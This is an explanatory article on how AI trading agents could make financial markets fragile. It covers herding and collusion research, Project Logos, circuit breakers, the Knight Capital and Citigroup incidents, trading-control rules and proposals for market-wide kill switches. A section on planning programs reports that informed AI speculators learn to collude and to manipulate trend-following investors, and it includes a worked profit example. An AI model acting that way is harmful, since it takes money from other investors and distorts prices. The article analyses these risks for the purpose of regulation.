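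The European Central Bank (ECB) describes a similar error, the hot stove effect, in simulated investors that choose between staying in a fund and withdrawing. Suppose staying pays 10 nine times out of ten and nothing if the fund defaults, for an average of 9, while withdrawing always pays 8. If the fund defaults when a program correctly values staying at 9, and the program gives the latest result a weight of 30%, its estimate drops to 6.3 and it starts withdrawing every time. Unless it experiments with staying again, that estimate is never corrected. Programs of this type usually experiment less as training goes on, so the effect of a default late in training is especially hard to reverse.

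Many separately trained programs could all learn to withdraw their money from a fund without copying each other or reacting to the same news. The fund would then have to sell assets to pay them. The ECB distinguishes this from collusion because the programs end up worse off, whereas collusion makes all of them richer.

Collusion among informed speculators reduces liquidity and makes prices less informative. In the example, bad news worth $10 lowers the price by $6.67 if the speculators compete but by only $5 if they hold back. A program that judged the news by the first fall would underestimate how serious it was, and the rest of the genuine correction would come when the news became public.

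### Exploiting investors who follow trends

The simple programs in the first study react to past results. In a second working paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave the programs the ability to plan, so they could anticipate how a trade now would affect later conditions. The abstract on Luohan Academy's page *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* lists the other participants as trend-following investors, who buy after rises and sell after falls, and arbitrageurs with limited means to correct the price. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) presented the research as showing how informed AI speculators could manipulate the trend-following investors.

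The scheme can work in either direction. Suppose speculators learn privately that a share has fallen in value from $100 to $95. In this simplified example, every 1,000 shares sold lowers the price by $1, every 1,000 bought raises it by $1, and orders are filled gradually as the price moves. Trend followers sell 500 shares for each $1 that the speculators' selling lowers the price.

| Step | Trades | Price afterwards |
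|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speculators sell 6,000 borrowed shares, at an average of $97 | $94 |
| 2 | Trend followers see the fall and sell 3,000 | $91 |
| 3 | Speculators buy back 4,000, at an average of $93 | $95 |
| 4 | The news comes out, and speculators buy back the last 2,000 at $95 | $95 |

The speculators earn $20,000. They would have earned $12,500 if they had sold 5,000 shares, stopped when the price reached the true value of $95, and bought the shares back after the announcement. The other $7,500 is what the trend followers lose by selling shares worth $95 at an average of $92.50.

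In the first step, the speculators deliberately push the price below what they know the share is worth. Without trend followers this would gain them nothing, because they would buy the extra shares back at the same low prices at which they sold them. The scheme also fails if arbitrageurs buy the 3,000 shares that the trend followers sell. The price then stays at $94, and the speculators are back to a profit of $12,500. But arbitrageurs may not have enough money to do this, and they don't know whether the share is worth $95 or $85.

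If there are several speculators, the third step requires each to hold off buying. With two, the first to buy back 2,000 shares pays an average of $92, and the second pays $94. Each therefore has an incentive to buy early, which would end the fall before the trend followers had sold. According to Goldstein, the planning programs solve this problem using a method similar to the price triggers in the first study but more complicated, and the simpler programs don't solve it.

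The fall from $100 to $91 is partly a genuine correction and partly a small flash crash, since about 44% of it reverses. A program that classified the whole fall as temporary and held out for $100 would not get that price, while one that classified it all as lasting might sell at $91, before the partial recovery.

The planning programs exploit traders that expect recent price moves to continue, as the language-model agents in Ouyang and Sui's market did, so they might exploit such agents too. Nobody has shown this, because one study used only language models and the other used only reinforcement learning programs. A trading firm could reduce its exposure by making its agent wait before following a short trend with no identifiable cause, but the agent would then join real trends later.

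### Project Logos

Central banks have begun running their own experiments. In April 2026 the Bank of England told Parliament that it was working with other countries to study how AI agents might affect trading, with tests focused on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Its partners in Project Logos are Germany's Bundesbank and two centres of the Bank for International Settlements.

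BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to know how the agents interpret information, divide their money among assets and respond to limits over time, and which conditions make the agents' decisions more or less alike. In June 2026, BIS listed the project as ongoing and had published no results.

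Comparing the two kinds of manager under the same conditions should help show whether they move together because they share information or because they share models. If the fixed-rule managers also sell together after a piece of news, the news is probably enough to explain it. If only the language-model agents do, their common training is a more likely cause. The project is about how managers divide money among assets, so it may be more useful for understanding slow movements like those of the second half of 2026 than crashes that last minutes.

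### From simulated markets to real ones

Goldstein argues that experiments on algorithms transfer to real markets better than experiments on people, because an algorithm can't distinguish an experiment from a real market. But the other traders in the simulation may not behave like real ones, because real trend followers who keep losing money may change their strategy or run out of money. The argument is also weaker for language models, which can sometimes detect the difference. Gemini sold far less often when it recognised the wording of the 2013 AP hoax.

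Learning by trial and error is also slow. A small table with 100 market conditions and ten possible trades has 1,000 entries. Trying each one 100 times takes 100,000 rounds, or about 256 US trading days at one decision a minute. The market would probably have changed before the program finished. A firm would therefore train its program in a simulator before trading with real money, and the program would then face conditions that differ from its training (a distribution shift). Strategies that depend on the exact reactions of rival programs might stop working after that change, although programs that trade every few milliseconds would have many more chances to relearn them.

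Direct evidence is missing because, as Goldstein points out, market data don't show which traders use which algorithms. That also made the argument over China's quantitative funds so hard to settle. A regulator with access to account records could compare traders using the same model with traders using different ones in the minutes after the same headline. False headlines would be the most informative, since good judgement can't explain why everyone sold. If accounts using the same model traded much more alike than the rest, the model would probably be the reason, unless similar customers had chosen the same product.

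The amount of money agents control also matters. If each of the 150,000 Robinhood accounts connected to AI agents held $10,000, which is only a guess, they would hold $1.5 billion in total. Even if they sold everything at once, the sales would amount to little more than a third of the mutual fund's order in May 2010, and they would be spread across many stocks.

A single small company is more exposed. If 2% of those accounts each held $5,000 of its shares and sold them on the same false report, they would sell $15 million worth. For a share that normally trades $10 million a day, that is a day and a half's volume within minutes. The experiments don't show that the agents would react differently enough from one another to prevent this.

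## Circuit breakers, order limits and kill switches

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses or limits trading when prices move too far too fast. It can stop thousands of AI agents from selling on the same false headline, but it would also stop them if the headline were true, because it reacts only to prices. Trading firms have similarly blunt controls, including limits on order size and a kill switch that cancels a system's orders and stops it from trading.

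### Halts and price bands in the United States

US exchanges introduced market-wide halts after 19 October 1987, when the Dow lost 22.6%. The current thresholds are based on the S&P 500's fall from the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 pm | From 3:25 pm |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

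Since 2013, individual shares have also had price bands under a system called Limit Up-Limit Down. For most of the day, a large company's share can trade no more than 5% above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 10% for most smaller companies and wider for shares that cost $3 or less.

Suppose a large company's share has averaged $50 over the past five minutes. The price band runs from $47.50 to $52.50, and exchanges reject any trade outside it. If the best ask drops to $47.50 and stays there for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and then holds an auction to restart trading. In the last 25 minutes of the day, the band doubles in width and runs from $45 to $55.

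A band like this would have prevented the one-cent trades of May 2010, because a share averaging $30 could not have traded below $28.50 within seconds. But the band moves with the price, so it does little to stop a slower fall. If a share loses 1% a minute, its five-minute average stays only about 2.5% above the latest price, so the share can lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without triggering a pause.

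### 24 August 2015

The bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after heavy falls in China. According to a research note by SEC staff, exchanges paused trading 1,278 times that day in 471 shares and funds. Exchange-traded funds and similar products, which hold a basket of assets but trade like a single share, accounted for 1,058 of the pauses.

Some funds fell much further than the shares they held. One that held all the S&P 500 companies in equal amounts was down about 43% at its lowest, while the S&P 500 fell by at most about 5.3%.

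A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because market makers buy the fund when it trades below that value and sell the shares it holds. That morning, many of those shares had not opened or were paused. Suppose a fund holds ten shares worth $10 each at Friday's close. On Monday, six are trading 6% lower and four aren't trading at all. If the other four are also down 6%, the fund is worth $94, but if they are down 15%, it is worth only $90.40. A market maker can't tell how far the four have fallen and can't sell them to offset a purchase of the fund, so it will either bid well below $90 or not bid at all.

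Pauses in the funds themselves then slowed the recovery. Suppose the fund worth $94 has dropped to $75 because nobody was bidding. With a 5% band, it can rise only to $78.75 before the next pause, even though a higher price would be closer to its value. If each reopening starts from the last limit, the fund needs four pauses, or 20 minutes, to get back to $94.

The market-wide breaker did not trigger, partly because it followed the S&P 500, which was calculated using Friday's prices for shares that hadn't opened. This overstated the index. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, was down 7.8% at its lowest, enough to trigger a halt if the rule had followed SPY instead. But SPY may have fallen too far, so it was not clearly the better measure.

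The exchanges later changed how shares reopen after a pause. If the orders in the reopening auction are too lopsided to produce a price within a set range, the exchange extends the pause and widens the range. This makes a bad reopening price less likely, but trading stays paused for longer, which makes funds that own the share harder to price.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day.

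On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5% in the early afternoon. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7% within about six minutes. On 7 January the index fell 5% in the first 12 minutes of trading, and the loss reached 7% about two minutes after the halt ended. The regulator suspended the breaker that night. Its spokesman said the breaker was not the main cause of the falls but had drawn prices towards the threshold.

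China's thresholds were close together. After a 5% fall halted trading, a further fall of only 2.1% from the reopening price would close the market. In the United States, the S&P 500 has to fall another 6.5% after the first halt to reach the second threshold. Chinese shares were also volatile, and daily falls of more than 5% had been fairly common the previous summer. After the first halt, traders knew the market might soon close and had 15 minutes to prepare their sell orders.

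The CSI 300 rose 2% the day after the breaker was removed but finished January roughly 10% below its close on 7 January. Much of the month's fall was therefore probably a genuine correction, which the breaker may have compressed into a few minutes.

### The rush to sell before a halt

The magnet effect is the idea that a threshold attracts prices. Suppose an investor needs cash today, the market is down 6%, and it will close for the day if the fall reaches 7%. The investor thinks there is a 40% chance of an early close, and that being stuck until tomorrow would cost another 4% of the holding. Waiting costs 1.6% on average, so it makes sense to sell at once, even at a price 1% worse. If many investors do this, the price falls and an early close becomes more likely. At a 60% chance, waiting costs 2.4% on average, and even more investors want to sell.

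*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) derives a similar result mathematically. In the model, investors who have borrowed to buy shares can't reduce their holdings during a halt, so they reduce them beforehand. This lowers prices, increases volatility near the threshold and makes a halt more likely.

The evidence from real markets is mixed. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay, 2003) studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where a share could move no more than 7% in a day. Prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence that they did so near the lower limit was weak. In the United States, the Dow fell far enough on 27 October 1997 to trigger a half-hour halt, then reached the threshold for closing the market about 25 minutes after trading resumed, much as in China.

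These episodes don't prove that the threshold caused the rush, because a falling market can easily reach it by chance. If an index is half a percentage point above a threshold and its typical random move over ten minutes is 1%, it has a 62% chance of touching the threshold in that time even if nobody is rushing to sell. Researchers need to show that prices reach thresholds more often than chance alone would predict, and few days are similar enough to the worst falls to compare with them.

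The main evidence against the magnet effect comes from March 2020, when the US market reached the 7% threshold on four days but never reached the next one, at 13%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed these halts the following year and found no significant magnet effect. But on three of the four days the index reached 7% within six minutes of opening, which left traders little time to rush to sell before the halt.

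*How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) examines pauses in single shares on Nasdaq. Traders behaved differently when they expected a pause. Pauses helped traders settle on a new price, but afterwards volatility was higher and the gap between bid and ask was wider.

Together, the studies suggest that the magnet effect is real but depends on how the circuit breaker is designed. Traders have more reason to rush to trade when the next threshold is close and would shut the market overnight than when trading will resume in 15 minutes. The five-second pause of May 2010 fits this pattern, because it ended before anyone could lose much by waiting and traders had little time to anticipate it. By contrast, the KOSPI's 20-minute halt in June 2026 came less than an hour before the usual close, and the index closed even lower.

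### Knight Capital

A market-wide breaker does not protect a firm whose own program fails while the rest of the market is calm. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million because of a faulty software update.

According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, the firm had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent out its orders. On the eighth, an instruction meant for the new code activated an old, unused function instead. That function split a customer's order into small orders and sent them until the original was filled. Years earlier, Knight had moved the counter that stopped the function once an order was filled, and had not retested the function. Without a record of the trades already made, the function kept sending orders.

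In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led Knight's faulty system to make more than four million trades in 154 stocks, leaving the firm with unwanted purchases of about $3.5 billion and unwanted sales of about $3.15 billion. Before the market opened, another Knight system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers malfunction too.

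The unwanted positions grew by almost $150 million a minute on average. The account that collected them had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. At that pace, a working limit would have stopped the system in about a second. It would occasionally have interrupted legitimate trading too, but a brief interruption costs far less than a $460 million loss.

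A kill switch would have protected Knight less well, because somebody has to decide to use it. Knight's staff spent the 45 minutes working out what was wrong. A firm can avoid much of this delay by telling staff to stop the system first and investigate afterwards, though this will cause some needless shutdowns.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. New investors rescued the firm within days, and a rival took it over the following year.

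### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the dollar-value field. Each unit was worth about $7,650, so the system created an order for $444 billion. The UK regulators' notices of May 2024 give the amounts.

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Order the trader intended | $58 million |
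| Order the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Part that Citigroup's controls blocked | $255 billion |
| Part that reached the execution algorithm | $189 billion |
| Shares sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup's hard blocks, which a trader couldn't override, rejected $255 billion of the basket, but none of them applied to the basket as a whole. Its soft blocks only displayed warnings. The trader saw 711 of them in a pop-up window and could dismiss it without scrolling through the list.

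The execution algorithm limited the damage because it was set to spread the $189 billion of sales over the day. It had sold less than 1% of that amount when the trader noticed the mistake, but this was still 24 times the intended order. Trading was thin on a bank holiday in London, and several European share indexes dropped within minutes. Stockholm's main index briefly lost about 8%. Prices soon recovered, which made this a flash crash. Citigroup lost about $50 million.

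A hard limit on the value of a whole basket would have prevented the whole incident. Setting the limit at $1 billion and requiring a second person to approve anything larger would delay a few legitimate orders each year. Another warning would probably not have helped, because people learn to click past warnings when a system produces hundreds at once.

The FCA fined the bank's UK trading arm £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined it £33.9 million. The total was £61.6 million, after a 30% discount on each fine for settling. The fines were for weaknesses in the bank's controls that had lasted for years, as well as for the events of one morning.

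### What the law requires of trading firms

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in 2010. It applies to brokers that connect to a trading venue, including when they send orders for customers. The EU's rules are in MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, and RTS 6, a detailed regulation. Both have been in force since January 2018. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU.

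| Requirement | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before an order goes out | Credit or capital limits, price and size limits, a check for duplicates | Price limits, maximum order value and volume, a cap on the number of messages |
| Testing | Regular review of the controls, which the chief executive certifies every year | Tests outside the live market, yearly stress tests at twice the recent peak in activity, limits on a new algorithm's first live trades |
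| Monitoring | Immediate reports of completed trades to surveillance staff | Alerts within five seconds of a problem |
| Kill function | Not named in the rule | The firm must be able to cancel all its unfilled orders at once |

The EU rules would have addressed Knight's failure more directly, because they require firms to test an algorithm before using it and again after any substantial update. But neither set of rules specifies how low a limit must be. A maximum order value of $500 billion would still count as a limit, but it would have let Citigroup's mistaken basket through.

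The recent changes in Europe concern venues more than trading firms. An EU directive that member states had to put into national law by 29 September 2025 strengthened the duty of venues to halt trading in an emergency. It also gave the European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates national regulators, the task of setting out principles for the design of circuit breakers. The FCA's review of algorithmic trading controls at British firms, published in August 2025, applied existing requirements and added no new ones.

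Neither set of rules exempts AI. The EU definition covers any computer algorithm that decides features of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement, so it includes an LLM agent that places trades. In the United States, orders from a customer's agent must pass the broker's checks, which test whether an order is too large or too far from the market price. But if 3,000 customers' agents each sell $5,000 of the same small company's shares after a false report, each order passes even though the orders total $15 million.

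### Proposals for market-wide guardrails

On 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the possibility of a new control. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) noted that trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly. Agents that respond in similar ways to the same prompts could then amplify volatility. Regulators would need to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain the models' combined behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models well.

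Breeden suggested using simulations, including those in Project Logos, to explore whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough and whether the agents' objectives could include public policy goals, such as keeping markets stable. She also suggested exploring whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would "limit or stop trading market-wide ...".

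This was a research question, with no threshold or operator specified for the switch. A conventional circuit breaker already stops trading across the market if prices fall far enough, whatever the cause. A new control would add something only if it acted earlier or stopped particular models while other traders continued.

Breeden said present rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that relying on a person to check everything an agent does is unlikely to be realistic. The Citigroup case supports this, since a human check failed even though the order was more than 7,000 times too large.

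The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee discussed the subject on 19 November and considered existing governance and safeguards an important foundation, according to its *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026). It said that as agents become faster and more autonomous, firms' own controls would need to evolve and the authorities would need to assess whether system-level safeguards were adequate. The committee wanted firms to test and monitor whether agents stay within their objectives and constraints. It did not recommend a new market-wide control.

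The committee also called for traceability for agents acting on behalf of consumers, meaning the ability to identify which agent acted, for whom and with what permissions. Some banks had already restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts. The committee said that questions of liability and redress needed to be answered quickly, and warned that weak arrangements could make a failure harder to find and contain.

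The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities but can't bind them. In June 2026 its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) set out 12 practices for consultation and described them as a menu that firms could apply. The final version followed in October, according to the Bank of Japan's *金融安定理事会による最終報告書「AIの責任ある導入に関する健全な実務慣行」の公表について*.

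Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) describes the 12 practices. Some concern how the firm is run, including board oversight, accountability, adding AI to existing risk management and the ability to adapt. Others cover a model's life cycle, from assessing its importance and risk to model selection, data, explainability, performance and human oversight. The rest deal with risks to computer systems. Each firm applies all 12 on its own, so several well-run firms can still sell at the same time.

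### Whether new rules are needed

The argument for relying on existing rules starts with past failures. Knight and Citigroup both broke requirements that were already in force, and ordinary size limits would have stopped both errors. Neither case involved modern AI, nor did the May 2010 crash, in which the fund's algorithm followed a simple rule about volume. The Bank of England committee also cited South Korea's leveraged funds, which follow a formula, as recent evidence that automatic rebalancing can amplify a fall. A guardrail that applied only to AI would have missed all of these cases, while circuit breakers and order limits apply regardless of the technology used to place the order.

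An industry group, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), made a related argument in its July 2026 response to the FSB's consultation. It asked for guidance that is principles-based, proportionate and technology-neutral, and opposed turning the practices and case studies into prescriptive requirements. It also welcomed the FSB's recognition that failing to adopt AI can create risks. The association has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but detailed rules for a fast-changing technology go out of date, and a firm could comply with them while missing a newer danger.

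Supporters of new rules argue that present controls each apply to a single order, firm or price. None of them shows a regulator, before 50 firms sell together, that those firms are all using the same model. A circuit breaker halts trading only after prices have fallen, and a price band protects one share but doesn't show why 300 others are falling too.

British MPs have accused the authorities of being too slow. Insurance Journal reported in April 2026 that Parliament's Treasury Committee had called the Bank of England's approach to AI "wait-and-see", which the Bank disputed. The MPs also criticised the finance ministry for not committing to bring large AI and cloud companies under the UK's critical suppliers regime by the end of the year. The regime lets financial regulators oversee outside companies on which many firms depend. The ministry added five suppliers to it on 17 November. Two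 days later, the Bank of England committee welcomed this but judged that the regime would only partly address some of the risks from the most advanced AI.

For errors inside one firm, enforcing the existing rules looks more useful than writing new ones. But regulators can't see enough across firms. Orders in the EU and Britain already carry a code that identifies the firm's algorithm without showing which supplier's model it uses. Adding the model to regulators' records would cost far less than a new kill switch, and no switch aimed at a faulty model could work without that information. The records would also need to show what the model is allowed to do, since two firms can give the same model very different instructions.

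Low adoption is a reason to delay choosing thresholds for a new control, because nobody yet knows how these agents behave in a real crisis. It is a weaker reason to delay collecting data, because regulators who start only after agents are widespread will have no record of calmer times for comparison.

### What a mass shutdown would do to liquidity

Shutting down AI traders removes their purchases as well as their sales. Suppose a share is heading for a 5% fall, and the size of a fall is proportional to the amount for sale and inversely proportional to the number of bids. If AI traders account for a fraction *s* of the selling and a fraction *d* of the bids, the fall without them is

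5% × (1 − *s*) / (1 − *d*).

| AI traders' share of selling | AI traders' share of bids | Fall after a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 2.5% |
| 40% | 40% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 60% | 10.0% |

A shutdown helps only if AI traders supply a larger proportion of the selling than of the bids. An operator would have to estimate both proportions during a crash, when they may be changing by the second. Shutting AI traders down is easiest early in their adoption, when they supply few bids. If they become the main market makers, shutting them down could empty the order book, much as market makers' automatic pauses did in May 2010.

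Halting the whole market avoids part of this problem, because no one needs bids while trading is stopped. But the 2010 pause worked because buyers returned when trading resumed. A kill switch that stayed on would keep the AI traders' bids out of the reopened market. People and older programs might replace those bids, but probably at lower prices and in smaller amounts.

A shutdown can also leave firms with half-finished trades. An agent might have bought $10 million of shares and be about to sell futures as protection when the kill switch stops it. If the shares then fall by another 5%, the firm loses $500,000 on a position it never meant to keep. Letting stopped agents reduce their holdings would solve this for one firm, but agents that own shares would do so by selling, which the operator wants to prevent.

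The supplier of a faulty model might switch it off before any regulator does. This would stop the agents from making decisions but, unlike a kill function, could leave their existing orders in the book. In a falling market, faster traders would sell to those outdated bids, and the agents' owners would bear the loss. Firms that use an outside model therefore need a separate program that cancels the agents' open orders when the model stops responding.

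Limiting how fast agents can sell is less drastic than shutting them down. If brokers let each customer's agent sell no more than a tenth of a holding per minute, the 3,000 agents with $15 million of a small company's shares would take ten minutes to sell them all, and their owners could cancel the remaining sales if the report turned out to be false. But the first reported denial of the tariff story in April 2025 took 22 minutes, by which time the agents would have finished selling. A limit strict enough for that case would stretch the sales over half an hour or more, and if the bad news were true, customers would still be holding falling shares while everyone without an AI agent sold ahead of them.
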